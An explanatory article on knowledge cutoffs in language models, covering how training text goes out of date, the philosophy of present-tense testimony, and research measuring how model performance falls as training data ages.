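# Outdated testimony and knowledge cutoffs in language models

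## What is a knowledge cutoff, and in what sense is a training corpus testimony?

A knowledge cutoff is the date at which a language model's information about the world ends. A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece; ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Before release, the model learns from a body of text called a training corpus, which the developer has to stop collecting at some point in order to build the model. People then ask it questions for months or years. In that time officials leave office and prices change, but the model's answers can still describe the earlier state of affairs in the present tense.

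Printed reference works have always gone out of date too. A guidebook from 2015 lists restaurants that have since closed, but the year is on its title page, and a sensible reader allows for its age. An answer from a language model is usually undated, and it may draw on sentences that different people wrote in 2009, 2017 and 2023.

### From text to weights

Training has two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the developer gathers a very large amount of text, much of it from the web, and software splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. The procedure repeats this step across the whole corpus. If the corpus contains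 many sentences like "Anne Hidalgo is the mayor of Paris", the model comes to assign a high probability to "Hidalgo" after "The mayor of Paris is Anne". Researchers use the term "parametric knowledge" for what a model can answer from its trained weights alone, without search or supplied documents.

Perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts a text, is calculated from the same probabilities. To calculate it, we average the natural logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next, reverse the sign, and raise *e* to the result. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens, and a lower value means that the model predicted the text better.

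Pretraining alone produces a program that continues documents. In the second stage, post-training, the developer trains the model further on example dialogues and on judgements of which replies are better, until it answers questions as an assistant would. Anthropic (2026) writes on its Transparency Hub that Claude Sonnet 5.5 was pretrained on large and diverse datasets to develop language capabilities, then underwent substantial post-training to make it an effective assistant. The training data include public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and text that other models generated.

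Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that the vast majority of providers label their models by version and don't change a version's weights after release, so those weights can't contain anything from after the release date. They note one exception, which is that a developer can supply newer information through the system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before every conversation that the developer can rewrite at any time. They cite a report that the system prompt of Claude's chat application told a model with a cutoff of November 2024 that Donald Trump was the current president and had taken office on 20 January 2025, presumably because someone at Anthropic expected the model to get this wrong. Such a patch can correct one prominent fact, or a few dozen, but it doesn't update the rest of what the model learned from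 its corpus.

### The corpus as testimony

Philosophers use the word "testimony" much more broadly than lawyers do. It covers any case in which someone tells another person something, aloud or in writing, and that person believes it on the teller's word. Most of what anyone knows about history or distant cities comes from testimony, as does everyone's knowledge of their own date of birth. Philosophers have long disagreed about what entitles people to believe it. David Hume held that trust in a report must rest on experience of how often such reports turn out to be true. His contemporary Thomas Reid held that a hearer may trust a speaker by default, unless there is reason for doubt. The age of a report matters on either view. For Hume, it matters because we know from experience that some kinds of report quickly become outdated. For Reid, learning that a report is ten years old may well be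 a reason to doubt it.

A training corpus fits this description fairly well. A language model has not observed who the mayor of Paris is, so its output on the subject depends on what people knew and wrote down. If those people were mistaken, the output is likely to be mistaken too. If they were right but the mayor has since changed, the output is wrong even though nobody made an error. The "is" in each person's sentences refers to the time when that person wrote them, the writing time.

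A training corpus is not testimony in every respect. Much of any corpus, such as novels, exam questions and computer code, makes no assertions. The writers were addressing human readers and didn't know that their words would be used to train a model. Text generated by other models is at best a report of a report, and a page generated in 2026 could easily repeat something the model learned from 2023 text. One may also doubt that a language model believes anything, or that anyone can tell it anything in the full sense. The comparison with testimony still holds, because the user is the one who ends up with the belief. Someone who accepts "Anne Hidalgo is the mayor of Paris" from a model is indirectly accepting the word of whoever wrote it but, unlike an ordinary listener, can't ask that person when it was written.

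### Five times

Five different times bear on such an answer, and ordinary talk of "the cutoff" runs several of them together.

Suppose a journalist writes in a 2023 article about cycle lanes that "Anne Hidalgo is the mayor of Paris". The writing time is 2023, and the sentence is true then, as Hidalgo had been mayor since 2014.

A crawler (a program that copies web pages in bulk) copies the article in, say, the autumn of 2025. The crawl date is a poor guide to when the sentence was written, since the same crawl copies pages from that morning and from fifteen years before.

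The developer then closes the corpus and publishes January 2026 as the model's stated cutoff. A stated cutoff is the date a developer gives as the end of a model's training data or knowledge. Anthropic's help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives the same date for three real models, Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 4.7. The journalist's sentence is still true in January 2026.

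If the model is released in June 2026, after further months of post-training and testing, the sentence will already be false when customers first use the model. *BlindToChange* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026), a benchmark of recent changes of this kind, gives 28 March 2026 as the day Hidalgo left office.

Finally, in December 2026 (the asking time), a user asks who the mayor of Paris is. The elapsed time is about three years measured from the journalist's report, or about eleven months measured from the stated cutoff. Paris changed mayors a little over eight months before the question.

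The reason for a wrong answer depends on where the change falls in this sequence. Hidalgo left after the stated cutoff, so a corpus that ended in January could not have contained a report of her departure. It would have mentioned the election due in Paris in March 2026, so by December a careful reader of that corpus would have had grounds to suspect that the office had changed hands. If she had left in 2024, the corpus would have contained reports from both before and after her departure. A wrong answer would then have come from how training weighed those reports, and a later cutoff might not have fixed it.

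### What developers publish

Of the five times, most users can look up only the stated cutoff, the release date, and the time on their own clock. The dates below come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* and *Claude Opus 5*, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash*, with two exceptions in the last column. The day OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra comes from LLM Reference, an independent catalogue of models. The date for Gemini 3.8 Flash is that of its model card, as listed in Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index of the company's technical summaries.

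| Model | Developer | Stated cutoff | Release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | June 2026 | 1 September 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | May 2026 | 24 July 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 30 April 2026 | 3 September 2026 (announced) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | March 2026, but January 2025 in some domains | 2 September 2026 (model card) |

For the models in the table, the gap between stated cutoff and release ranges from about two months to about five. Paleka and colleagues noticed in 2025 that cutoffs were moving closer to release dates, and later Anthropic models fit the pattern. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Models overview* listed a June 2026 cutoff for all four of the company's newest models. The developers of all the models in the table could have collected at least some text about Hidalgo's departure, though for Gemini 3.8 Flash this depends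 largely on whether French local politics is among the domains that stop in January 2025. The Paris example still applies to older models that developers keep in service. For a model with a June 2026 cutoff, any office that changed hands in September 2026 illustrates the same point.

Anthropic, unusually, publishes two dates for each model. The first is the "reliable" knowledge cutoff, the date through which Anthropic says the model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". The second is the training-data cutoff, presumably the date of the latest text in the corpus. For Claude Opus 4.5, released on 24 November 2025, the reliable cutoff is May 2025 and the training-data cutoff is August 2025. The model was trained on some text from the three months in between, but not enough for Anthropic to vouch for its knowledge of that period. The gap probably exists because people go on writing about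 an event for years, so when a corpus closes, little has been written about its last months. If a minister resigned in July 2025, the corpus would contain a few weeks of reports about the successor and several years of reports about the minister.

Someone who doesn't know that a model can have two cutoff dates can easily misread them. On its help page, Anthropic lists July 2025 as the end of Claude Haiku 4.5's training data, while the comparison table in its technical documentation gives the model's "knowledge cutoff" as February 2025. Both are right, because the first is the date the training data ends and the second is the date up to which the model's knowledge is reliable.

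For Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1, the two dates coincide. The reason is unclear. Anthropic may have found a way to make the final months of a corpus count for more, or it may have changed how it sets the reliable date. If the explanation above is correct, we should still expect these models to be less accurate about June 2026 than about June 2025.

Google DeepMind publishes a single cutoff date for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but warns that the model's information runs to March 2026 in some domains and may stop at January 2025 in others. *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) gives the same warning about the model's predecessor, and says that the predecessor was built on the earlier Gemini 3.6 Flash. The gap between domains may be the result of newer training that covers an older base unevenly, although Google DeepMind does not offer that explanation itself. The warning doesn't list the domains, so a user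 with a particular question cannot tell which date applies.

A stated cutoff is less precise than its format suggests, even when a developer gives an exact day, as OpenAI does. According to Paleka and colleagues, developers publish the date to tell users when answers may start to become unreliable, and they don't guarantee that the model knows nothing about later events. The date may refer only to the pretraining data, in which case user ratings collected afterwards for post-training can add a small amount of newer information. Some developers, including Mistral, publish no explicit date.

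Paleka and colleagues also ran a small experiment on an August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had a stated cutoff of October 2023. Asked when President Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, the model replied that there was no public record of a meeting. When the researchers added a system prompt that falsely gave its cutoff as November 2023, the model gave the correct date, 15 November. They are cautious about this result because newspapers had discussed a possible visit in October, so the model could have guessed the day. Errors in the opposite direction probably matter more to users. A model's effective cutoff, the measured date at which its knowledge of a given source or kind of fact ends, can be well before its stated cutoff.

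### Ignorance and assertion

As a published cutoff suggests, the problem with an old model is often that it lacks information about anything after a certain month. A model with a cutoff of January 2026 has nothing to draw on if a user asks who won a prize in October 2026. If it replies that it does not know, the user loses a few seconds. Anthropic warns its customers that its models may be unaware of events after their cutoffs.

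The question "Who is the mayor of Paris?" mentions no recent event, so nothing in it shows that the warning applies, and years of training text support an answer. "Anne Hidalgo is the mayor of Paris" is a present-tense claim, meaning a claim about what is true at the time of asking, and in December 2026 it is false. The same training would have supported a dated claim, which is tied to a stated time, such as "As of January 2026, Anne Hidalgo was the mayor of Paris." That claim remains true. A model with fixed weights and no search cannot have information about later events, but it does not have to assert, as a fact about today, what was last known to be true in January. The problem of outdated testimony concerns that assertion.

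## What does a model learn from a present-tense sentence that has lost its date?

A newspaper reader who reads "Anne Hidalgo is the mayor of Paris" takes "is" to refer to the day the paper came out. If she clips the sentence and passes it on without the date, the next reader understands every word but can't tell which day the writer meant. Philosophers of language have argued for decades about what the second reader has and what he has lost. Their distinctions are useful here because much of a training corpus also reaches the model without a date.

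### "Today" and Rip van Winkle

David Kaplan's *Demonstratives* (1989) separates two kinds of meaning in words such as "I", "now" and "today", which he calls character and content. Character is the rule that every competent speaker knows, for example that "I" refers to whoever is speaking or writing and "today" refers to the day of speaking. Content is what a speaker says on a particular occasion by following the rule. If a woman says "I was insulted yesterday" on Monday and again on Tuesday, the character is the same both times, but the content changes from a claim about Sunday to one about Monday, and only one of those claims may be true. Formally, Kaplan treats a character as a function from contexts (who is speaking, when and where) to contents, and the content of a sentence as a function from possible circumstances to truth or falsity.

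A speaker who wants to say the same thing a day later therefore has to change the words. Kaplan takes this point from Gottlob Frege, who observed that "today" has to become "yesterday". This is easy for anyone who keeps track of time, but Kaplan asks what happens to someone who doesn't, such as Rip van Winkle. In the version that Božičković (2017) discusses in *Retaining a Belief*, Rip sleeps for twenty years and wakes up thinking he has slept for one day. Suppose he believed, just before he fell asleep, that it was a nice day. If he wakes and thinks "yesterday was a nice day", he is thinking about a day about twenty years too late. It seems to follow that he has lost his original belief merely by losing track of time. Kaplan finds this strange, but he offers no rule for which sentence would now express what Rip used to believe.

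John Perry discusses the case in *Rip Van Winkle and Other Characters* (1997), where he claims that it is "remarkably easy" to retain a belief. A later essay, *Retention and Meaning*, describes his solution, which is that Rip can fall back on other ways of thinking about the day, such as "that day, the one I remember" or "the day on which I acquired this belief". These pick out the right day even though Rip would misdate it. Božičković argues that none of the accounts of Rip he examines, including Perry's, is satisfactory.

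If Perry's solution works, it is because Rip has a memory that connects his belief to one particular day. The reader of the clipping can make a similar connection by thinking "on the day someone wrote this, Hidalgo was the mayor". A language model seems to lack even this connection, because training on the sentence attaches no label linking it to a document or a day. The model keeps something like the sentence's character, in the form of a tendency to produce "Hidalgo" after certain words, but it may keep nothing equivalent to "that day".

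Writers don't need to state the date to write about the present. Kaplan imagines a kidnapped heiress in the trunk of a car who knows neither the time nor where she is. When she thinks "It is quiet here now", she still refers to the right place and time. The missing date becomes a problem when someone reads the sentence at another time.

### One proposition or many?

"Anne Hidalgo is the mayor of Paris" contains neither "now" nor "today", and philosophers disagree about whether the present tense refers to a particular time as those words do. In this debate, a proposition is what a sentence expresses and what a person who accepts the sentence believes. Eternalists hold that a proposition can never change from true to false. On their view, the journalist who wrote the sentence in 2023 expressed the proposition that Hidalgo is mayor at that time in 2023, which will always be true. Temporalists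 hold that the sentence can express a proposition that specifies no time, which was true in 2023 and is false in December 2026.

Mark Richard published a well-known argument for eternalism in 1981. Suppose that Mary has never given up a belief, and that while Nixon was in office she believed he was president. We would not conclude that she believes today that Nixon is president. But that conclusion follows if she originally believed the time-free proposition that Nixon is president and still believes it. Eternalism doesn't have this consequence, because on that view Mary still believes that Nixon was president at that earlier time. Richard considers and rejects the temporalist reply that retaining a belief means moving it into the past tense.

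Berit Brogaard (2017), in *Time and Tense*, replies on the temporalists' behalf that people accept arguments of the same form when the conclusion is less absurd. For example, they accept that if John dreamed yesterday that he was president, and is dreaming the same thing now, then he is dreaming that he is president. Most people also see nothing obviously wrong with the argument about Mary when it names Obama instead of Nixon. Brogaard suspects that we reject the Nixon version because nobody could be so badly informed, not because the reasoning is invalid.

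She then uses memory to argue against the eternalists. People seem to store events in the past tense ("a red car left the scene") but store things that last, such as a phone number, in the present tense with no time attached. One of her examples is a wife who says that thirty years into her marriage she still believed her husband was a police officer, although he had lost the job after two years. The wife doesn't mean that she still believed something about the year of her wedding. In another example, John falls into a coma in December, when Mary is due to give birth in January. He wakes four months later, thinks it is still December, and says that Mary is pregnant. According to Brogaard, his belief has no date in it, since he doesn't believe that Mary is pregnant in April.

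Brogaard's examples are convincing about how people store lasting facts like "Hidalgo is the mayor", but it's less clear that they settle what a proposition is. Eternalists and temporalists can agree that the journalist's testimony covers only 2023, but they describe the problem differently for a reader who remembers the sentence and not its date. If eternalism is right, the reader has lost part of what the journalist said and can recover only that Hidalgo was mayor at some time. If he repeats the sentence in December 2026, he unknowingly expresses a new proposition, about December 2026, on which the journalist gave no testimony. If temporalism is right, he still has the whole proposition and repeats exactly what the journalist said, but he has held on to the belief for too long because he doesn't know when the journalist vouched for it and so can't judge whether it is still true.

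### Sixteen to one

Temporalism perhaps describes a training corpus more naturally, since pretraining treats a string of words the same way whatever year it comes from. The effect on the model's predictions is easy to calculate in a simple case.

Suppose that one person held an office for eight years and a successor has held it for six months when the developer closes the corpus. Suppose also that people wrote the sentence "The director of the museum is ..." at the same rate throughout, each time with the name that was then correct. Eight years is 96 months, so the old name appears 96/6 = 16 times for every appearance of the new one. Let *p* be the probability that the model gives to the old name, and 1 − *p* the probability that it gives to the new one. Training reduces the average surprise of the model's predictions, which is

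L(p) = −(16/17) ln p − (1/17) ln(1 − p)

This is lowest where *p* = 16/17, or about 0.94. Training rewards a learner for reaching this value because it predicts the corpus best. But if an application always returns the most probable name, the user will get the former director's name every time. At a constant rate of writing, the new director would need eight years in the job to be named as director in as many sentences as the former one.

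The odds are worse for Paris. A corpus that closed at the end of June 2026 would cover about twelve years with Hidalgo as mayor and three months with her successor. It would mention Hidalgo as mayor about 48 times for each mention of her successor, and the same calculation gives Hidalgo a probability of 0.98.

Real writing rates aren't constant, and a new appointment usually brings a burst of coverage. If people wrote about the new museum director four times as often as about the old one, the ratio of old mentions to new would fall to four to one, and the old name's share would still be 0.8. The 0.94 is also only a share of mentions, not the chance that the former director is still in the job. It would be the same even if every writer in the last six months of the corpus knew about the change.

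### Putting the year back

Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021), in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, call this effect averaging. In their example, training text from several seasons includes statements that the basketball player LeBron James plays for the Cavaliers and statements that he plays for the Lakers, and a model trained on both may end up with low confidence in either answer.

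An ordinary model learns P(*y* | *x*), the probability of a missing word or phrase *y* given the surrounding text *x*. Dhingra and colleagues wanted a model that learns P(*y* | *x*, *t*), where *t* is the year the text appeared, so they put the year in front of each piece of training text, in the form "year: 2014". They applied this to T5, a Google model that learns by filling in blanks. Their main version had 737 million weights, which is very small by current standards. They trained it on news articles from 2010 to 2018, with names and dates blanked out, from a collection containing a million articles for each year.

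They trained this "Temporal" model alongside two alternatives. The "Uniform" model was trained on the same articles, and for the same amount of training, but without the years. The "Yearly" system had nine models, one for each year, and sent each question to the model for the question's year. Questions from years after 2018 went to the 2018 model.

To test the models, the researchers built TempLAMA, a set of 50,310 fill-in-the-blank questions whose answers change over time. They started from Wikidata, a public database whose facts often have start and end dates, and picked nine relations, including sports team, employer, political party and head of government. They wrote a separate question for each year a fact held. The correct completion of "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for ..." is Real Madrid for 2012 and Juventus for 2019. The F1 score measures how much the words in the model's answer overlap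 with those in the correct one, from 0 to 100.

| Model | Questions about 2010–18 | Questions about 2019–20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| T5 without the news articles | 17.8 | 15.3 |
| Uniform (no years) | 28.1 | 19.8 |
| Yearly (nine models) | 28.5 | 21.8 |
| Temporal (year in front) | 29.6 | 22.2 |

The year helped only a little. It added 1.5 points for the period the training text covers and 2.4 points for the two years after it, while training on news at all added about ten points for the earlier period. Every model scored below 30, so many of the wrong answers must have involved facts the model had not learned, which a date cannot supply. The benefit also depended on model size. Across all years, the year made no useful difference to a small version of T5 (20.5 with it, 20.7 without), but it raised the score of a version with 11 billion weights from 28.4 to 30.5.

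The pattern of errors is better evidence of averaging than the totals. The Uniform model did well on facts that lasted many years and worse on facts that lasted less than five, while the year-specific models did the opposite. Asked who chaired the US Federal Reserve in 2019, the Uniform model answered Janet Yellen, who had held the post for four of the nine training years. The Temporal model correctly answered Jerome Powell, who had held it for less than one. But the Uniform model also erred towards a later name when it gave Theresa May as head of the British government in 2011, five years before she took office. Averaging favours the name most prominent in the text, which is often, though not always, the older name, as it was in the museum example.

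None of the models predicted a change that came after 2018. The Temporal model did better on 2019 and 2020 because it was more likely to carry forward facts that had stayed the same. It had also learned, to some extent, which facts were likely to last. The researchers took questions that it had answered correctly for 2018 and moved the year forward, as far as 2029. Its confidence in the 2018 answer fell faster if the answer had varied between 2010 and 2020 than if it had been constant.

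Dhingra and colleagues also tested the models on 86 questions they wrote by hand, ranging from the location of the Space Needle to the host city of the NBA All-Star Game. T5 without the news training was equally confident for every year and kind of fact. Both news-trained models were less confident for later years, and least confident about the facts that change most often. The Temporal model's confidence in stable facts barely changed until 2022, then began to fall even for landmarks. The researchers warn that 86 questions is a small sample and that their measure of uncertainty also depends on how many answers a question could have.

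Dates also made the model easier to update. When the researchers trained the Uniform model further on a mixture of news from 2019 and older articles, it improved on 2019 but got worse on 2010–18. The Temporal model lost very little on the earlier years as long as no more than 60 percent of the mixture was new. With an equal mixture, it matched a model retrained from scratch for 300,000 steps after only 10,000 further steps. This makes sense if averaging is the problem, because adding a year to each sentence means that "plays for the Lakers" and "plays for the Cavaliers" are no longer conflicting ways to fill the same blank.

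Later researchers have applied the same idea with different methods. *Towards Effective Time-Aware Language Representation* (2024) presents BiTimeBERT 2.0, which is trained on three tasks that use the dates and time expressions in news. *TiMoE* (2025), which is closer to the Yearly system, combines models from different periods and uses the question's date to switch off those from later periods. On a test its developers designed, it scored about 3 percent higher than general-purpose models of similar size that had the date only in the wording of the question, again a modest gain, and it gave fewer outdated answers. *TIME* (2026) lists several newer tests of reasoning about time, including ChronoSense and EvolveBench, which covers invalid timestamps and mismatches between the period of a text and that of a question.

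### Can a model work out the date for itself?

The sixteen-to-one calculation assumes a reader with no clues about the date, but real documents are full of them. News articles carry datelines, and a mention of "President Obama's second term" narrows a page's date to within four years even if the page never names a year. A model that predicts each word from everything before it will use such clues because they improve its predictions.

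The objection is sound as far as it goes, and a formula shows how far that is. The probability that a model should give to an answer *y* after some text *x* is an average over the years *t* from which the text might come:

P(y | x) = Σ P(t | x) · P(y | x, t)

The first factor, P(*t* | *x*), is the chance that a text like *x* dates from year *t*. A dateline of May 2026 at the top of the page puts nearly all the probability on the last months of the corpus, so the new museum director's name becomes the better prediction. The 0.94 figure applies when *x* contains no clue to its date and the probability is spread over eight and a half years.

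In the news collection that Dhingra and colleagues used, only about 3.9 percent of sentences name a year between 2010 and 2018, and 2.1 percent name the year of publication. They think this small fraction probably allowed the Uniform model to improve as much as it did. But their models filled blanks in single sentences, while current models train on much longer stretches of text. A date at the top of an article can now inform every later prediction in it, so the averaging within dated documents is probably much weaker than it was for T5.

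But clues to the date in the training documents help only if the question contains some too. A user who types "Who is the mayor of Paris?" gives no date, and the present tense is compatible with every year in the corpus. An application can add the current date to the system prompt, and the GPT-4o experiment by Paleka and colleagues, in which a false cutoff date changed the model's answer, suggests that dates placed there have an effect. But if the current date is later than anything in the corpus, such as December 2026, the model has to extrapolate from the latest period it has, as the Temporal model did for 2019 and 2020.

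A document's date can also mislead. Dhingra and colleagues point out that news articles describe historical and future events, so the publication date doesn't always match the time a sentence is about.

Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark also looked for dates inside the models in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023). They recorded models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes a text, for items with known dates such as historical figures and news headlines. They then fitted probes, small statistical models that predict the date from those numbers. A linear probe, which takes a weighted sum, did almost as well as a more flexible one with 256 artificial neurons. They conclude that the models represent time linearly, or at least that a linear method can decode it.

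The headlines matter most to the objection because a headline's date is close to when it was written. If a probe can estimate that date, some information about when people wrote things survives training. But the researchers supplied the correct dates when they fitted the probes. The probes' success shows that the information is available in the activations, but not whether the model uses it to give a 2026 report more weight than a 2019 one when answering a question. Even an accurate date for an event doesn't show how long its result lasted. For example, a model could correctly date Hidalgo's election to 2014 but have no information that she has since left office.

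Park and colleagues study recall directly in *Does Time Have Its Place?* (2025). They trace time-specific facts to what they call temporal heads, which are attention heads, components that carry information from one position in a text to another. Such heads could help explain how a model gives different answers to "Who was the mayor of Paris in 2010?" and "Who was the mayor of Paris in 2020?". A user who asks who the mayor is gives the heads no year to work with, only a present-tense verb.

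## How much does performance fall as training text ages?

How much a language model's performance falls as its training text ages depends on what people use it for and on what has changed since the text was written. An old model that names the wrong mayor of Paris may still translate a letter or summarise this morning's news well. Researchers study this loss as temporal misalignment, which occurs when a model's training text comes from a different period than the text or questions it is tested on.

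New words and topics appear between the two periods. The word "COVID-19" occurs nowhere in text from 2018. Facts also change, as when Hidalgo left office. Less obviously, the right label for a text can change. An American politician's tweet attacking the president probably came from a Republican in 2015, when Barack Obama was in office, and from a Democrat in 2020, under Donald Trump. A program that learned to guess politicians' parties from 2015 tweets would assign such tweets from 2020 to the wrong party.

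In this example, the label changed because a fact changed. In *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) distinguish changes in language from changes in the relation between a text and its correct label. But they think the two are hard to separate, and they measure only the combined effect.

### Predicting later text

The most general test measures how well a model predicts text from after its training period. In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) trained a model with 287 million weights on documents up to September 2017 and tested it on documents from 2018 and 2019. For comparison, they trained a second model of the same design on the same amount of text, some of it from 2018 and 2019, so any difference between the two should come from the age of the training text. The table gives each model's perplexity,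 where lower is better.

| Test documents | Some training text from 2018–19 | Training text ends in 2017 | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| News | 21.11 | 22.45 | 6.3% |
| News, larger collection | 18.38 | 21.33 | 16.0% |
| Abstracts of scientific papers | 21.38 | 23.07 | 7.9% |

The 16 percent partly reflects how recent the comparison model's training text was. In the larger news collection, about 35 percent of that model's training documents came from the test years, compared with 6 percent in the smaller one.

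In all three collections, the gap widened as the test documents got newer. It widened fastest for proper nouns and numbers, and faster for politics and sport than for lifestyle. A model 60 percent larger had lower perplexity overall, but its gap widened at the same rate. By the end of 2019, the smaller model trained on recent text did better than the larger one trained without it.

A later, much larger experiment gave a similar figure. Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025), in *TiC-LM*, trained models with up to 3 billion weights on 114 successive copies of the web, made between May 2013 and July 2024 by Common Crawl, a free public archive. On web pages from months later than its training data, a 3-billion-weight model's perplexity was about 16 percent higher than that of a model trained on every month. That figure is an average over gaps from one month to eleven years, so it can't be converted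 to a yearly rate or compared closely with the two-year result from 2021.

Some of this misalignment is seasonal rather than a result of ageing. Nylund, Gururangan and Smith (2023), in *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models*, trained 58 copies of a small T5 model, each on a single month of news from 2012 to 2016, and tested every copy on every month. Each copy did best on its own month, with perplexity 4.4 percent below the average for that month. On the same calendar month in other years, perplexity was almost exactly average, and on different calendar months in other years it was 0.8 percent above average. A model trained on one December therefore has a slight advantage on the next, presumably because holidays and sports seasons recur. Part of the performance a model appears to lose over six months may therefore return after twelve.

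### When the right label changes

Labels can go out of date much faster than the language does. Luu and colleagues collected eight tasks from four domains. The two Twitter tasks were to predict a politician's party and to classify names as people, organisations or places. The two tasks on scientific papers were to classify technical terms by type and to predict which of two conferences had published a paper. The three news tasks were to identify an article's publisher, classify how it framed an issue, and summarise it. The last task was to predict the star rating of a Yelp review.

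The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, for each task by training it further on examples labelled with the correct answers. They made a separate version for each period, using roughly the same number of examples each time, and tested the versions on the same texts. Some years' texts are harder than others, and without a fixed test this difference in difficulty could look like an effect of ageing.

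To summarise the results, they defined a temporal degradation score. Let S(t′→t) be the score on texts from period *t* of a model fine-tuned on period *t′*. The loss from misalignment is

D(t′→t) = −[S(t′→t) − S(t→t)] × sign(t′ − t)

The term in square brackets compares the misaligned model with one fine-tuned on the test period itself. The sign is −1 if the fine-tuning data are older than the test and +1 if they are newer. Models usually do worse in both directions, so without the sign the losses would form a V around the test period. With it they form a rising line, and least-squares regression gives the slope:

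TD(t) = | Σ (D(t′→t) − D̄)(t′ − m) / Σ (t′ − m)² |

The sums run over the fine-tuning periods *t′*, *m* is the average of those periods, and D̄ is the average of the losses. The final score is the average of TD(*t*) over all test periods, and it estimates how many points a model loses for each year of misalignment.

We can estimate this roughly for the party task from the first and last years alone. Scores are in F1 points. In sorting tasks like this one, F1 combines the share of texts given a label that deserve it with the share of texts deserving the label that get it. On tweets from 2020, the version fine-tuned on 2020 scored 78.0 and the version fine-tuned on 2015 scored 48.4. D is therefore 0 for 2020 and −29.6 for 2015, and a line through these two values rises 29.6 points over five years, or 5.92 a year. On tweets from 2015, the 2015 version scored 91.4 and the 2020 version scored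 45.8, a difference of 45.6 points over five years, or 9.12 a year. The average of the two rates is 7.52. Luu and colleagues, who also used the years in between, report 7.72.

A score of 48.4 is about what random guessing would achieve, so after five years the model had lost essentially all its ability to do this task. Some of that loss came from a change in the balance of parties in the data, not in how politicians write. Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in the 2015 data, and by 2020 the ratio had reversed, so a model that had learned to guess "Republican" when in doubt would usually be wrong.

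Performance fell fastest on the party task. For Yelp ratings, the score was 0.26 points a year and performance was only weakly related to age, apparently because people go on praising and complaining about restaurants in much the same terms. The rate also varied widely between tasks on the same website over the same five years. On Twitter, recognising the type of a name had a score of 0.96, about an eighth of the party task's score.

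Nylund and colleagues repeated some of these tests on T5 models with up to 3 billion weights and found that performance fell roughly linearly as the gap between training and test text grew. For their largest model, each year of separation reduced accuracy on the party task by about 7.7 percent but raised perplexity on news by only about 0.5 percent. Perplexity is averaged over every word of an article, so it would hardly have shown that the model had become unreliable at a particular task.

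### Can newer training make up for older training?

Developers often train an existing model further instead of starting again, so it matters which stage needs recent data. Luu and colleagues found that recent labelled tweets helped GPT-2 much more than recent unlabelled ones. The model scored 48.4 on the 2020 party test after fine-tuning on labelled tweets from 2015. Pretraining it further on unlabelled tweets from 2020 before that fine-tuning raised the score to 50.8. Fine-tuning on labelled tweets from 2020 instead, with no extra pretraining, raised it to 78.0.

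In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) tested whether recent fine-tuning data makes up for old pretraining. They pretrained four models, each with 1.5 billion weights, on web text ending in 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022. They fine-tuned each model on every period of five tasks from the earlier study, and calculated separate degradation scores for the age of the fine-tuning data and the age of the pretraining data. The table gives the scores for four of these tasks, in points lost per year.

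| Task | Age of fine-tuning data (Luu and colleagues) | Age of fine-tuning data (Longpre and colleagues) | Age of pretraining data (Longpre and colleagues) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Party of a tweet's author | 7.72 | 4.93 | 0.28 |
| Publisher of a news article | 5.46 | 5.63 | 0.59 |
| Summary of a news article | 1.38 | 2.91 | 0.73 |
| Type of name in a tweet | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.23 |

Averaged over all five tasks, each year of misalignment lowered scores by 2.84 points in fine-tuning and 0.41 in pretraining. Longpre and colleagues emphasise that the second figure isn't zero, even though every model had been fine-tuned on data from the right period. That emphasis seems fair, but the loss is still only about four points in a decade. The true effect of old pretraining may be larger, since a web crawl from 2022 also contains many pages from 2013, which makes the four models more alike than their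 dates suggest. These tasks also depend much less on particular facts than a question about a mayor does.

Performance fell more steeply when the test was newer than the pretraining text than when it was older. But newer models still lost some performance on older material, and the 2022 model did worse than earlier ones on tests from the Obama years. An old test can therefore understate how good a new model is, which complicates comparisons between models.

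The effect of old pretraining was also stronger in the 1.5-billion-weight model than in one with 20 million weights, where it averaged 0.08 points a year. The smaller model may have been unable to pick up subtle differences between periods. Together with the result from Lazaridou and colleagues, this suggests that making a model larger does not stop it from going out of date, although none of these models is close in size to a current one.

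### Updating instead of retraining

One remedy is to keep training a model as new text comes in, but the model may then get worse at old text. When Lazaridou and colleagues updated their model on a stream of new documents, its performance on new text declined more slowly, but it also lost much of what it had learned about the past. Researchers call this loss catastrophic forgetting.

Li and colleagues studied the trade-off using eleven years of web crawls. They trained a model on the crawl from May 2013 and then updated it on each later crawl in turn. For comparison, they also trained new models from scratch at intervals of about two years, each on all the data available by then. They measured all of these models against one trained on the whole period up to July 2024.

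When each update used only the newest crawl, the models' perplexity on earlier months averaged about 8.5 percent higher than that of the model trained on everything. The researchers then used older crawls for half of every update, a method called replay, and made the adjustments to the weights smaller as the years went on. Together, these changes almost eliminated the forgetting. Across all months, the updated models nearly matched models retrained every two years, with 2.6 times less computation. They did better than the retrained models on the current month, because a model retrained every two years is out of date most of the time.

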